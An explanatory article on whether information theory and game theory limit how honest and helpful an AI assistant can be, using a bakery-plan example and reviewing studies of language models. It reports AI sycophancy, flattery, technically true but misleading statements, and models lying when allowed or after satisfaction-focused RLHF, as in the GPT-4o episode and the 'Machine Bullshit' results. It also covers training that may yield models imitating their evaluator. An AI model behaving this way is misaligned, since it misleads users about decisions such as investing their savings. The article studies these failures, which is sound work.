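# Can information theory limit how honest and helpful an AI assistant can be?

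## What the question means, and the tools it needs

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on large language models. Developers want these assistants to be both helpful and honest. For example, Anthropic wants its Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest", according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how they should behave. Some researchers doubt that an assistant can always be both. A few have tried to prove that it cannot, using information theory (the mathematics of how much a message can reveal) and game theory (the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide). What such a proof establishes depends heavily on how its author defines "honest" and "helpful".

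A user with $30,000 in savings might show an assistant her plan for a bakery and ask whether it is any good. She is plainly excited and hopes for praise. But the plan is not good, because her projected sales will not cover the rent, and she needs to know that before she signs the lease.

Something close to this has happened. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. VentureBeat's article *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* described a widely shared Reddit post about pitching ChatGPT an idea for a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

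### Honest, truthful, helpful, liked

A reply to the baker can be good in several ways. It is *honest* if the assistant says what it believes and does not try to create a false belief. It is *truthful* if what it says is in fact true, whatever the assistant believes. It is *helpful* to the extent that it improves her decisions, judged by her own goals. And it wins *approval* to the extent that she, or a person hired to rate answers, likes it when reading it. These qualities come apart easily:

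| Reply | Honest | Truthful | Helpful | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your sales won't cover the rent." | yes | yes | yes | probably not |
| "This will work", from an assistant that misread the lease | yes | no | no | yes |
| "This will work", from an assistant that noticed the problem | no | no | no | yes |
| "People love fresh bread", said to steer her away from the rent | no | yes | no | yes |
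| "The rent sinks it, but a shared kitchen at half the price could work." | yes | yes | yes | quite possibly |

The remark about fresh bread is the difficult case because every word of it is true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies this kind of deception as "pragmatic distortion", which covers technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, in practice treats a model's "belief" as whatever its answers consistently support. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement departs from that belief and is meant to be accepted by the listener. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no operational definition in the cases where nobody can find out what a model assesses as true.

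Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the distinction between honesty and truthfulness a formal shape. An answer about some variable is truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and honest if it names the value that the speaker thinks most probable given what it has observed. They prove that in suitable environments the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and in a position to guess correctly. Short of that, honesty is the easier demand. No assistant can always be right about next year's flour prices, but any assistant can report its best guess. (Their definition covers only half of honesty as used here: it has no clause against creating false beliefs with true statements.)

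A limit on one pair of qualities therefore need not apply to another. Suppose someone proved that no answer about the bakery could be both truthful and welcome, because this user dislikes all bad news. The assistant could still be both honest and helpful by telling her about the rent. She would be annoyed, but she would keep her savings. The proof would apply to helpfulness only if it used her approval as the measure of helpfulness, a substitution that is easy to make and to overlook.

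*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, shows how the substitution can go wrong. The update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the small group who tried the new model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, and later called that the wrong decision.

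*Sycophancy* means moving an answer further towards what the user thinks or wants than the evidence warrants. Some movement can be justified, because a user's opinion is itself evidence. Suppose that one bakery plan in ten is viable, and that nine in ten owners of viable plans are confident, as are six in ten owners of hopeless plans. An assistant that hears a confident owner can then use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to raise its estimate that the plan is viable from 10% to about 14%. Raising it to 60% on the same evidence would be sycophancy.

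Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, similarly judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, regardless of which answer is correct. They also found that four frontier models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. So a model can be sycophantic without seeking approval in the moment, though training on approval may still have produced the habit. Sycophancy can also make an answer more accurate. In the experiments of *BASIL* (2025), which use a Bayesian posterior as the standard, sycophancy usually moved models that had updated too little closer to the correct probability, by accident.

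Flattery needs a separate measure, since an assistant can disagree with a user and overpraise her in the same reply. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score the praise in a reply, subtract what the quality of the work and the user's expected ability would justify, and count any surplus as excessive. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from the model GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. The rate for business plans is presumably closer to the one for moral reasoning, since a business plan has no answer key.

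### Measuring what an answer reveals

To apply information theory, we need a *state* X, the fact that the assistant knows and the user does not. Here, X is "yes" if the bakery would survive and "no" if it would fail. The assistant is the *sender*, the user is the *receiver*, and the answer is a message Y. The user's *prior* is her set of probabilities for X before she hears Y, and her *posterior* is the set she holds afterwards.

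*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the user gives the bakery an even chance, her uncertainty is 1 bit. If she gives it one chance in ten, her uncertainty is 0.469 bits, because she has less left to learn.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which the message reduces that uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after she hears Y. If she starts at even odds and the assistant's yes or no is right nine times in ten, her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the answer gives her 0.531 bits of information.

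*Channel capacity* is the most mutual information that a means of communication can carry per use, whatever the odds on the input:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all distributions p(x)

A line that carries a yes or no and flips it one time in ten has a capacity of 0.531 bits, which it reaches when yes and no are equally likely. If the yes or no is whether a bakery is viable, and only one bakery in ten is, the same line delivers 0.211 bits.

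*KL divergence*, or relative entropy, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The divergence of a 90/10 posterior from a 50/50 prior is 0.531 bits. The number is familiar because mutual information is the average divergence of the receiver's posterior from her prior. Divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.737 bits.

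The *data processing inequality* means that nobody can add information about X by working over a message without a fresh look at X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

If a friend relays the assistant's verdict to the baker and reverses it one time in five, she hears the wrong verdict 26% of the time, and the information she receives falls from 0.531 bits to 0.173. If the friend only translated the verdict into French, no information would be lost.

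*Fano's inequality* turns missing information into mistakes. In words: if a message leaves a lot of uncertainty about the state, then anyone who guesses the state from that message must often guess wrong. For M possible states and a probability of error e,

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. With two states the last term vanishes, and 0.469 bits of remaining uncertainty force an error rate of at least 10%. The bound is a floor, and reality can be much worse. Suppose the plan has one of eight equally likely flaws and the assistant may send a single yes or no. Fano's inequality guarantees an error rate of at least 37%. In fact the user can do no better than 75%, because two messages allow her only two different guesses.

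### An assistant that always says the opposite

None of these quantities measures honesty. Suppose an assistant knows whether each plan is viable or hopeless and always says the opposite. It is never honest or truthful, but if viable and hopeless plans are equally likely, each answer provides one full bit of information, the maximum possible. A user who knows the assistant's habit can reverse each answer and always be right. An assistant that sincerely reports hunches no better than a coin toss is perfectly honest, but its answers provide no information about the plans.

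In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) proves a general version for *cheap talk*, games in which an informed sender sends messages that don't directly affect either player's payoff, and a receiver then acts. If the sender swaps the messages by any one-to-one rule and the receiver reinterprets them to match, neither player gains a reason to behave differently. So whenever messages influence the receiver, the same outcome can also arise with a sender who lies.

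How much the user learns depends on what she knows about the assistant's habit. If she takes the inverted answers literally, she is wrong every time, yet the mutual information is still 1 bit, because the formula uses only the joint probabilities of state and message, not how anyone reads the message. If she thinks the assistant is equally likely to always tell the truth or always invert it, the answer gives her no information about her bakery. If she thinks truth-telling is nine times as likely as inversion, the answer gives her 0.531 bits. Many theories assume that the receiver fully knows the sender's rule, and some also assume *commitment*, meaning that the sender fixes the rule before it learns the state. Users of real assistants may not know the rule.

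Attempts to measure alignment in bits face the same problem. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) describes an ideally aligned system as having, among other things, high mutual information between the goal a human intends and the goal the agent has. An agent that always pursued the opposite of the intended goal would also meet this condition, so it may be necessary for alignment but can't be sufficient.

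### Deception as misinformation in expectation

To account for honesty, the mathematics must include how a message changes the listener's beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one, and deceptive if such signals systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give a shell game as a counterexample. A ball lies under one of three cups. A player lifts one cup and finds nothing, so the probability for each remaining cup rises from one third to one half. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of a false state has risen, even though the player has learned something. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

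A further proposal combines a test of accuracy with the speaker's own outlook and defines deception as *misinformation in expectation*. A speaker deceives with a statement s if the speaker expects s to leave the listener more surprised to learn the truth:

E[−log₂ q(ω|s)] > E[−log₂ q(ω)]

Here q(ω) is the listener's probability for the actual state ω, and E averages over what the speaker believes about the world and about the listener. A speaker who makes an honest mistake passes the test, because they expect their statement to inform the listener.

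The definition handles true but misleading statements well. Suppose the assistant gives the bakery a 10% chance while the user gives it 50%. The assistant says, truthfully, that a bakery two streets away opened with a similar plan and has queues every morning, and it expects this to raise her estimate to 80%. By the assistant's estimate, her average surprise at the truth rises from 1 bit to 2.12 bits, so the remark is deceptive even though it is true. If the assistant had instead said that most such bakeries close within two years, and expected her estimate to fall to 20%, her average surprise would have dropped to 0.52 bits.

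A harder case comes from a reader's comment on Zack M. Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*. A seeker looks for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west, and asks a witness. Two thirds of witnesses name the right direction and the rest name the opposite one, and the seeker knows these proportions. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker now gives south a probability of two thirds and north one third, and walks the wrong way. But the probability given to north has risen from a quarter to a third, so the seeker's surprise at the truth has fallen from 2 bits to 1.58, and the witness's answer does not count as deceptive under the definition. This result depends on using a logarithm to measure inaccuracy. Under the Brier score, another measure, which adds up squared errors over all the states, the seeker's beliefs get worse, from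 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis note that specialists have not settled which measure is correct.

The definition's second difficulty is silence. If the assistant praises the bakery's logo and leaves the user's belief at 50%, it has not moved her away from the truth, so it has not deceived her under the definition. Fallis and Lewis would agree that keeping someone ignorant differs from deceiving her. Sobel compares a message with the others the sender could have sent. By that standard, praising the logo is deceptive because the assistant could have warned her about the rent. The choice between these standards matters a good deal for assistants because omission is the easiest way to please a user.

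There is also an objection in principle. Deception in the ordinary sense is intentional, and *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) argues that purely information-theoretic terms cannot express an intention. The proposal addresses this by using the speaker's expectations instead of intentions, but that helps only if someone can find out what an assistant expects its words to do.

Measuring deception by belief change at least matches how people use the word. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models play roles such as a seller talking a buyer into viewing a house, and scored how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs were at the end than at the start. Across 60 dialogues, this score correlated with human ratings of deceptiveness at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count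 of false statements. The listeners were also language models, so the result is better evidence of what observers call deceptive than of what deceives a person.

### Where a limit could come from

One possible source of conflict is a shortage of bits. If the assistant can give the baker only one short verdict, which must both please and inform her, there may not be enough bits to do both. The *rate-distortion function*, the fewest bits that keep the average error below a chosen level, quantifies this conflict. A longer answer would fix the shortage.

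Allowing a longer answer doesn't resolve conflicting goals. An assistant trained to keep customers happy has no reason to mention the rent, even when it has plenty of room to do so. Sobel considers a standard class of games in which the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver would choose, such as a larger investment. These games have no equilibrium in which the sender is certain to tell the whole truth, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain by changing only its own.

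The remaining source is feedback that does not distinguish true answers from pleasing ones. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an engineer who marks a model's verdicts on pieces of computer code. If all the engineer's marks in training are correct, a model that has learned to report faults gets the same marks as one that has learned to predict what the engineer will say. The two give different answers only later, on faults too subtle for the engineer to see. The marks therefore carry zero bits about which model the training has produced, and by the data processing inequality, no further processing of them could extract any. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no other reason to prefer one capable model to another *may* produce the one that imitates its evaluator, but they do not prove that it will.

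A limit from any of these sources is real, in the sense that matters to people who build or use assistants, if it holds for every possible assistant and rests on assumptions that deployed assistants meet. The extra sycophancy in the GPT-4o update fails the first condition. It was a fault rather than a limit, because OpenAI and its users had a less flattering version before the update, and OpenAI restored it within days. Fano's inequality meets the first condition, since it applies to any sender and any listener, but it is doubtful that deployed assistants meet the assumptions behind the limit. A sentence of twenty words, each chosen freely from a list of a thousand, could carry up to 199 bits, while saying whether a bakery will fail takes only one. "Every possible assistant" must also include those that ask the baker a question, give a probability, or show her the arithmetic on the rent,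 and a proof about an assistant that can only say "yes" or "no" doesn't cover them.

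## One short answer that must be both true and pleasing

Suppose the baker will accept only one word from the assistant, "yes" or "no". Let T be the true answer to her question, W the answer she wants and A the assistant's reply. When T is "no" and W is "yes", any reply misses one of the two. Over many questions and users, this gives the smallest exact trade-off between truth and approval:

P(A ≠ T) + P(A ≠ W) ≥ P(T ≠ W)

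The left side contains the share of replies that are false and the share that are unwelcome. The right side is the share of questions on which the truth is unwelcome.

If T and W differ, A cannot equal both, so at least one of the events on the left occurs. The chance that at least one of two events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. This proof doesn't depend on how T and W are related, and it applies even to an assistant that knows everything about bakeries and the user.

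### When truth and wish differ 30% of the time

Suppose truth and wish differ on 300 questions in every 1,000. Different assistants then produce different mixtures of failures:

| What the assistant does | False replies | Unwelcome replies |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0 | 300 |
| Always says what the user wants | 300 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin whenever the two differ | 150 | 150 |
| Tries to tell the truth, but errs on 100 questions where the truth was welcome | 100 | 400 |

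The first three assistants each have 300 failures, the minimum possible. A developer who tolerates at most 50 false replies must accept at least 250 unwelcome ones, however good the training. The last assistant has 500 failures, 200 more than the minimum. Better training could remove those 200 without making more replies false or unwelcome.

The inequality is about truthfulness and approval only, so it sets no limit on how honest or helpful an assistant can be.

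Whether hedging reduces the conflict depends on how the penalty grows with the gap between the reply and each target. Suppose "yes" counts as 1, "no" counts as 0, and the assistant can reply with a probability. When the truth is unwelcome, a reply of 50% is half a unit from the truth and half a unit from the answer the user wants, so the two gaps add up to 1, just as they do for a plain "yes" or "no". If the penalty is the square of the gap, however, the two penalties add up to only a half. Hedging therefore helps if halving a gap more than halves its penalty.

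The assistant can remove the conflict by giving its reply two parts, one that states the true verdict and another, such as the tone or an explanation, that makes the reply welcome. Two yes/no parts allow four different replies, enough for every combination of truth and wish. The previous section's reply, that the rent sinks the plan but a shared kitchen could work, has this form. It succeeds only if the baker's approval depends on the second part, so it won't help if she only cares about hearing "yes".

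The conflict also shrinks if users' wishes change when they learn the truth. Suppose 200 of the 300 users who hoped for a different answer see the arithmetic and are then glad that nobody told them "yes". The truth is now unwelcome on only 100 questions, so the bound falls from 30% to 10%. If every user ends up preferring the truth, the bound falls to zero. So a developer who collects ratings as soon as users see the replies may face a larger conflict than one who collects them a month later, even with the same users and replies.

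### When the message is too small for the truth

In the yes/no example the assistant has room to send the whole truth, and falls short of it only when it chooses to please. A different limit applies when the message is too small. To state it, choose a distortion d, a penalty for the gap between the true state X and the receiver's conclusion X̂. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all rules p(x̂|x) with E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

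In words, R(D) is the fewest bits per question that keep the average penalty at or below D.

Take a question on which yes and no are equally likely, and let a wrong conclusion cost 1 and a right one 0. D is then simply the error rate, and for error rates up to one half

R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂(1−D)

The formula follows from Fano's inequality, which uses the same function h, called the *binary entropy*. The receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and may keep at most h(D), so the message must supply at least 1 − h(D) bits. If the message carries only half a bit per question, h(D) must be at least 0.5, so the error rate must be at least about 11%.

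Half a bit only makes sense across several questions. Suppose the baker has three plans, each as likely to be viable as not, and the assistant can send only one "yes" or "no" to cover them all. If it reports on one plan and she guesses about the others, she is wrong about one plan in three on average. She does better if the assistant sends the majority verdict and she applies it to all three. A quarter of the time, the plans all have the same answer and she makes no mistakes. Otherwise she is wrong about exactly one, so her overall error rate is 25%. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 17.4%, which better codes can approach over long batches.

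The floor also depends on how uncertain the user is at the start. If only one plan in ten is viable, that uncertainty is 0.469 bits per plan, so half a bit per plan is enough to make errors arbitrarily rare, again over long batches.

A different definition of distortion can reduce the requirement further. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) defines distortion as the usefulness lost in the receiver's final action, so errors that don't change the action add no distortion. Suppose the bakery's monthly profit or loss could be any of eight equally likely figures. Telling her the exact figure takes 3 bits. If she should sign the lease for four of the figures and not for the other four, telling her whether to sign takes only 1 bit.

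None of these errors comes from a wish to please. An assistant with half a bit per fair question will be wrong at least 11% of the time even if its only aim is to inform. (When the two sides have different penalties, the calculation turns into a game, which the treatment of Bayesian persuasion takes up.)

A chatbot's text can hold plenty of information, so the reader's attention is more likely to be the limit. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) model the link between a person's beliefs and choices as a channel with limited capacity. Their decision-maker maximises expected utility minus a penalty for each bit of information that passes from beliefs to choices. In their simulations with three options, a moderate penalty led the decision-maker to settle on the option that was best on average, and a very high penalty led it to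 choose at random.

If something similar holds for readers, a longer reply won't necessarily help. The baker might read four careful paragraphs about rent and remember only "it liked my plan" or "it didn't". The two-target inequality then applies to that single impression, and adding a second part to the reply doesn't avoid it. The assistant may do best to put the verdict first. But Arumugam and colleagues simulated choices and did not measure how much people take from a chatbot's answer, so this limit is possible but not established.

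### Speakers who predict their listeners

Cognitive scientists use a family of models called the *rational speech act* framework to describe how a speaker chooses among a few possible messages. In these models, the speaker predicts how a listener will interpret each message, and the listener interprets the chosen message by considering why the speaker chose it.

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) uses a game with three faces. One has only a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has a hat and glasses. The speaker may name one feature, and says "glasses". A literal listener would give the two faces with glasses equal chances. A more thoughtful listener notices that a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which fits only that face. If the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a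 literal listener would pick the right face on hearing it, the thoughtful listener gives the face with glasses and a moustache a 60% chance.

The general rule for the speaker is

S(u|m) ∝ exp(α[log L(m|u) − C(u)])

Here m is the meaning, u is the utterance, L(m|u) is the probability that the listener recovers m from u, and C(u) is the effort of saying u. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours better utterances.

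Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that when speaker and listener repeatedly adjust to each other under this rule, they maximise a weighted sum of understanding and the randomness of the speaker's choices, where randomness represents saved effort. A small change turns the rule into a rate-distortion problem, in which the pair minimises bits minus α times expected utility. Both versions' predictions closely matched people's interpretations in an earlier experiment with the three faces, with correlations of 0.98 for the original rule and 0.97 for the modified one.

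Zaslavsky and colleagues also found an abrupt change at α = 1 in a basic game. In this game, all meanings are equally likely, there is one utterance available for each meaning, speaking takes no effort, and there are no strict rules about which utterance fits which meaning. The weighted sum is highest with perfect communication when α is above 1, and with noise that tells the listener nothing when α is below 1. Perfect communication is possible in both cases, and a pair with a low α fails to reach it only because the weighted sum puts too little value on being understood.

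### The mushroom guide

The same framework can describe a speaker who weighs honesty against helpfulness. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) score an utterance by

U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Honesty is +1 if the utterance is literally true and −1 if it is false. The experimenters give the language model all the facts, so a false statement also contradicts information the model was given. Helpfulness is the average reward the listener gets by acting on the utterance, so it measures the quality of the listener's decisions rather than the listener's approval.

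In the main task, a language model plays a guide to tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern. Each of these features is worth between −2 and +2 points of tastiness, and the mushroom's value is their sum. A tourist who knows none of these values must choose one of three mushrooms. The guide may only state a value for one feature, for example "Spotted is worth +1". With six features and five values, there are 30 possible messages.

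In this game, exaggeration can help the tourist more than any true message. Suppose red is worth 0, blue −2, spotted +1, solid 0 and striped −1, and the patch holds a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). The tourist takes the message literally, treats every unmentioned feature as worth zero, and picks each mushroom with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. The most helpful true message, "Blue is worth −2", gives an average reward of 0.28, while the false "Spotted is worth +2" gives 0.47. With these numbers, the lie scores higher only if λ is above about 0.91.

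The conflict comes from the list of permitted messages. Thirty messages can carry up to 4.9 bits, more than the 1.6 bits needed to name the best of three mushrooms. But the guide may not say "take the red spotted one", which would be both true and more helpful than either message. The size of λ also depends on arbitrary units. If a false statement scored 0 instead of −1, the speaker would prefer the lie once λ reached about 0.84, so a λ of 0.5 does not mean that a speaker values honesty and helpfulness equally.

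Liu and colleagues tested seven models of the time, with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Two of them, Mixtral and Llama 2, came in versions from before and after RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each cell the figure after the arrow is with reasoning:

| Model | True messages | Helpful messages | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 90% → 91% | 0.35 → 0.32 |
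| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% → 100% | 89% → 90% | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% → 96% | 66% → 73% | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Mixtral, before RLHF | 63% → 55% | 61% → 60% | 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Mixtral, after RLHF | 91% → 57% | 72% → 83% | 0.50 → 0.85 |
| Llama 2, before RLHF | 41% → 56% | 51% → 87% | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| Llama 2, after RLHF | 59% → 57% | 74% → 94% | 0.68 → 0.90 |

RLHF made both Mixtral and Llama 2 more truthful and more helpful when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. An assistant at a limit could not improve in both ways at once, so both models were short of any such limit before RLHF.

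Reasoning had mixed effects. With it, Mixtral after RLHF became more helpful but far less truthful, and the share of its lies that helped the tourist rose from 48% to 81%. Although this looks like a trade of truth for helpfulness, the lie in one printed example was a mistake. The model reasoned correctly that a spotted green mushroom was the best of the three, then told the tourist that green was worth +1, when it was worth −1. It could have sent the true message "Spotted is worth +2". Under the same assumptions about the tourist as above, the truth gives an average reward of 0.57 and the lie 0.15, so no value of λ favours the lie.

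A positive or rising fitted λ doesn't necessarily mean a model is less honest. GPT-4 never lied and was helpful nine times in ten, yet its λ was 0.35 because it chose useful facts. A speaker with a λ of zero would state true facts at random, including the value of green in a patch with no green mushrooms. When Llama 2 before RLHF used reasoning, its λ rose from 0.56 to 0.80, but its share of true messages also rose, by 15 percentage points.

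A further experiment did put truth and helpfulness in direct conflict. The guide could either say a given sentence or stay silent, and some of the sentences were false but helpful. Reasoning step by step under a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had a λ of 0.06, and 94% of the sentences it agreed to say were true. When the prompt said its job was to get tourists to tasty mushrooms and that it was allowed to lie, λ rose to 0.75 and the share of true sentences fell to 44%. The weight measured in such a test therefore depends partly on the model's instructions. Versions about houses and restaurant meals gave similar results for this model.

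### What later studies changed

These models are now several generations old, and later studies complicate both of the main findings. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama models before and after RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction in a simulated shop. When the model had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the model had information that the feature was missing, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The models had become less likely to report the facts, though they did not seem to have become confused about them.

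These results probably differ from those of Liu and colleagues because the feedback rewarded different things. RLHF can improve honesty if raters reward it, and damage it if they reward only customer satisfaction. Liang and colleagues also found that, after training, true but misleading statements harmed users' purchases more than unsupported claims did. Such a statement would get a full honesty score in the mushroom game, which counts only literal truth, but would lose points for helpfulness.

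The evidence on reasoning is mixed too. Liang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning increased empty rhetoric and misleading truths in models' advice, by 20.9 and 11.5 percentage points respectively for GPT-4o-mini. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made newer models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Flash, more likely to favour honesty. In one of the study's dilemmas, a manager praises you for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

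The two results are compatible because Yuan and colleagues asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive course of action for somebody else, which doesn't measure how honestly the models would describe a product themselves. The arguments in the reasoning may also contribute little to its effect. A second model that read the reasoning without the verdict predicted honest recommendations 97% of the time, but did no better than chance on deceptive ones.

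Newer models can also reveal more than self-interest would suggest. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani (2026) found that models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as theory predicts for an adviser whose payoff conflicts with the user's.

### Telling someone about a bad cake

The mushroom game leaves out feelings, which are the usual reason for shading the truth. Erica Yoon and colleagues built a model of polite speech for people in 2020, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to language models. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately rates it from one to five stars. The friend asks how it was. The speaker must choose one of eight replies, made from four descriptive words and their negations. The score of a reply u is

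U = ω_inf log P(s|u) + ω_soc E[V(s)|u] + ω_pre log P(φ|u)

The informational term is high if the listener can infer the true rating s. The social term is the value of the rating the listener infers, so it is high if she ends up thinking well of her cake. The presentational term is high if the speaker comes across as having the intended mixture φ of informativeness and kindness, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind.

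A small calculation shows why such a speaker is indirect. Suppose the cake deserves one star. "Terrible" makes the listener 80% sure of one star, with the other 20% on two. "Not amazing" makes her think one, two, three and four stars equally likely, and "amazing" makes her 99% sure of five, with the last 1% on one. With natural logarithms, equal weights on information and kindness, and no weight on presentation, "terrible" scores 0.49, "not amazing" 0.56 and "amazing" 0.18, so the speaker says the cake wasn't amazing.

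In the original study, people put a lot of weight on how they came across. The presentational weight was 0.62 for those asked to be informative, 0.54 for those asked to be both informative and kind, and 0.44 for those asked to be kind. The corresponding values of φ were 0.49, 0.36 and 0.37.

Murthy and colleagues gave the scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no, low or medium reasoning. Without special instructions, φ was 0.23 higher with low reasoning and 0.21 higher with medium reasoning than with none, meaning that the reasoning models projected more informativeness. But the models with and without reasoning were different products, for example o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

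Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, and more than they shifted people's. When the prompt asked models to make someone feel good, φ dropped sharply, the informational weight fell and the presentational weight rose. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy, in which the speaker tries to look kind while giving little weight to informing the listener or to her feelings. This reading is plausible, but they had instructed the models to behave this way and had not yet tested it on models trained to be sycophantic.

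They also tracked two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, during preference training with two datasets and two algorithms. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. With PPO, an algorithm that trains a model against a learned score, φ ended near 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset. With DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, φ came close to 1 for Qwen.

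In the model of politeness, honesty and kindness conflict by assumption whenever a cake is bad. The model's social term depends only on how many stars the listener thinks her cake deserves. Once she knows it deserves one star, the term is equally low whether the speaker was gentle or brutal. Apart from getting credit for seeming kind, the speaker can therefore please her only by leaving her thinking the cake is better than it is. Since this conflict is built into the formula, a fitted social weight cannot show that honesty and kindness conflict in general.

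Speakers can be kind in other ways when they choose their own words. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) first gave language models scenarios like those in Yoon's study, with eight fixed replies, and compared the models' choices with those of Yoon's participants. They then asked language models and a new group of people to reply in their own words. Only 35 of the 1,248 free replies used the "wasn't terrible" construction that is so useful in the restricted task. For poor performances, models often combined a compliment with a suggestion, which Zhao and Hawkins say balances kindness and information in a way that negation cannot.

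The free replies still reflected the speaker's true opinion. When evaluators compared a model's reply written for the stated rating with one written for a different rating, they preferred the matching reply about 76% of the time. They also preferred models' replies to people's in 66% of comparisons. These results don't prove that the conflict had gone, because the evaluators already knew the rating, and Zhao and Hawkins did not test whether a listener could recover it from the reply alone. But they are what one would expect if adding a second part to the reply eases the trade-off.

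The bakery example shows the same thing. Suppose each reply is scored from 0 to 1 for truth and for approval, with weight λ on approval and 1 − λ on truth. If the assistant can only say "yes" (truth 0, approval 1) or "no" (truth 1, approval 0), it will lie when λ is 0.7. If it can also say that the rent is too high but a shared kitchen could work, and that reply scores 1 for truth and 0.9 for approval, it will tell the truth with the same λ, or with any λ below about 0.91. A weighted sum therefore assumes a trade-off and cannot prove one. A proof would have to show that no reply scores well on both truth and approval, as the two-target inequality does for a single word.

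## Cheap talk: what is lost when the adviser's goal differs from the user's

Suppose the baker asks how much of her $30,000 to put into the bakery. The assistant knows which amount, from $0 to $30,000, would be best for her, but she doesn't. The assistant's company earns a commission on what she spends, so the assistant aims for an investment $1,200 larger than the best one. She knows about the commission. The assistant can give any figure, to the cent, and nobody will check it.

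In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener in this position can learn from cheap talk that she can't verify. In every equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. The baker might learn that her best sum lies between $5,400 and $15,300, but an assistant with this commission could not credibly be more precise.

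The usual worked example has a state ω that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action a. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the action and the one it wants:

receiver's loss = (a − ω)², sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The number b is the sender's *bias*. For the baker, 1 stands for $30,000, so a bias of $1,200 is b = 0.04.

### Why the intervals grow

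Exact figures fail because the assistant would always inflate them. If the baker believed every figure, it would add $1,200. If she expected that and subtracted $1,200, it would add $2,400. Intervals avoid this problem because reporting the next interval up would raise her investment by a large step, usually to more than the assistant wants.

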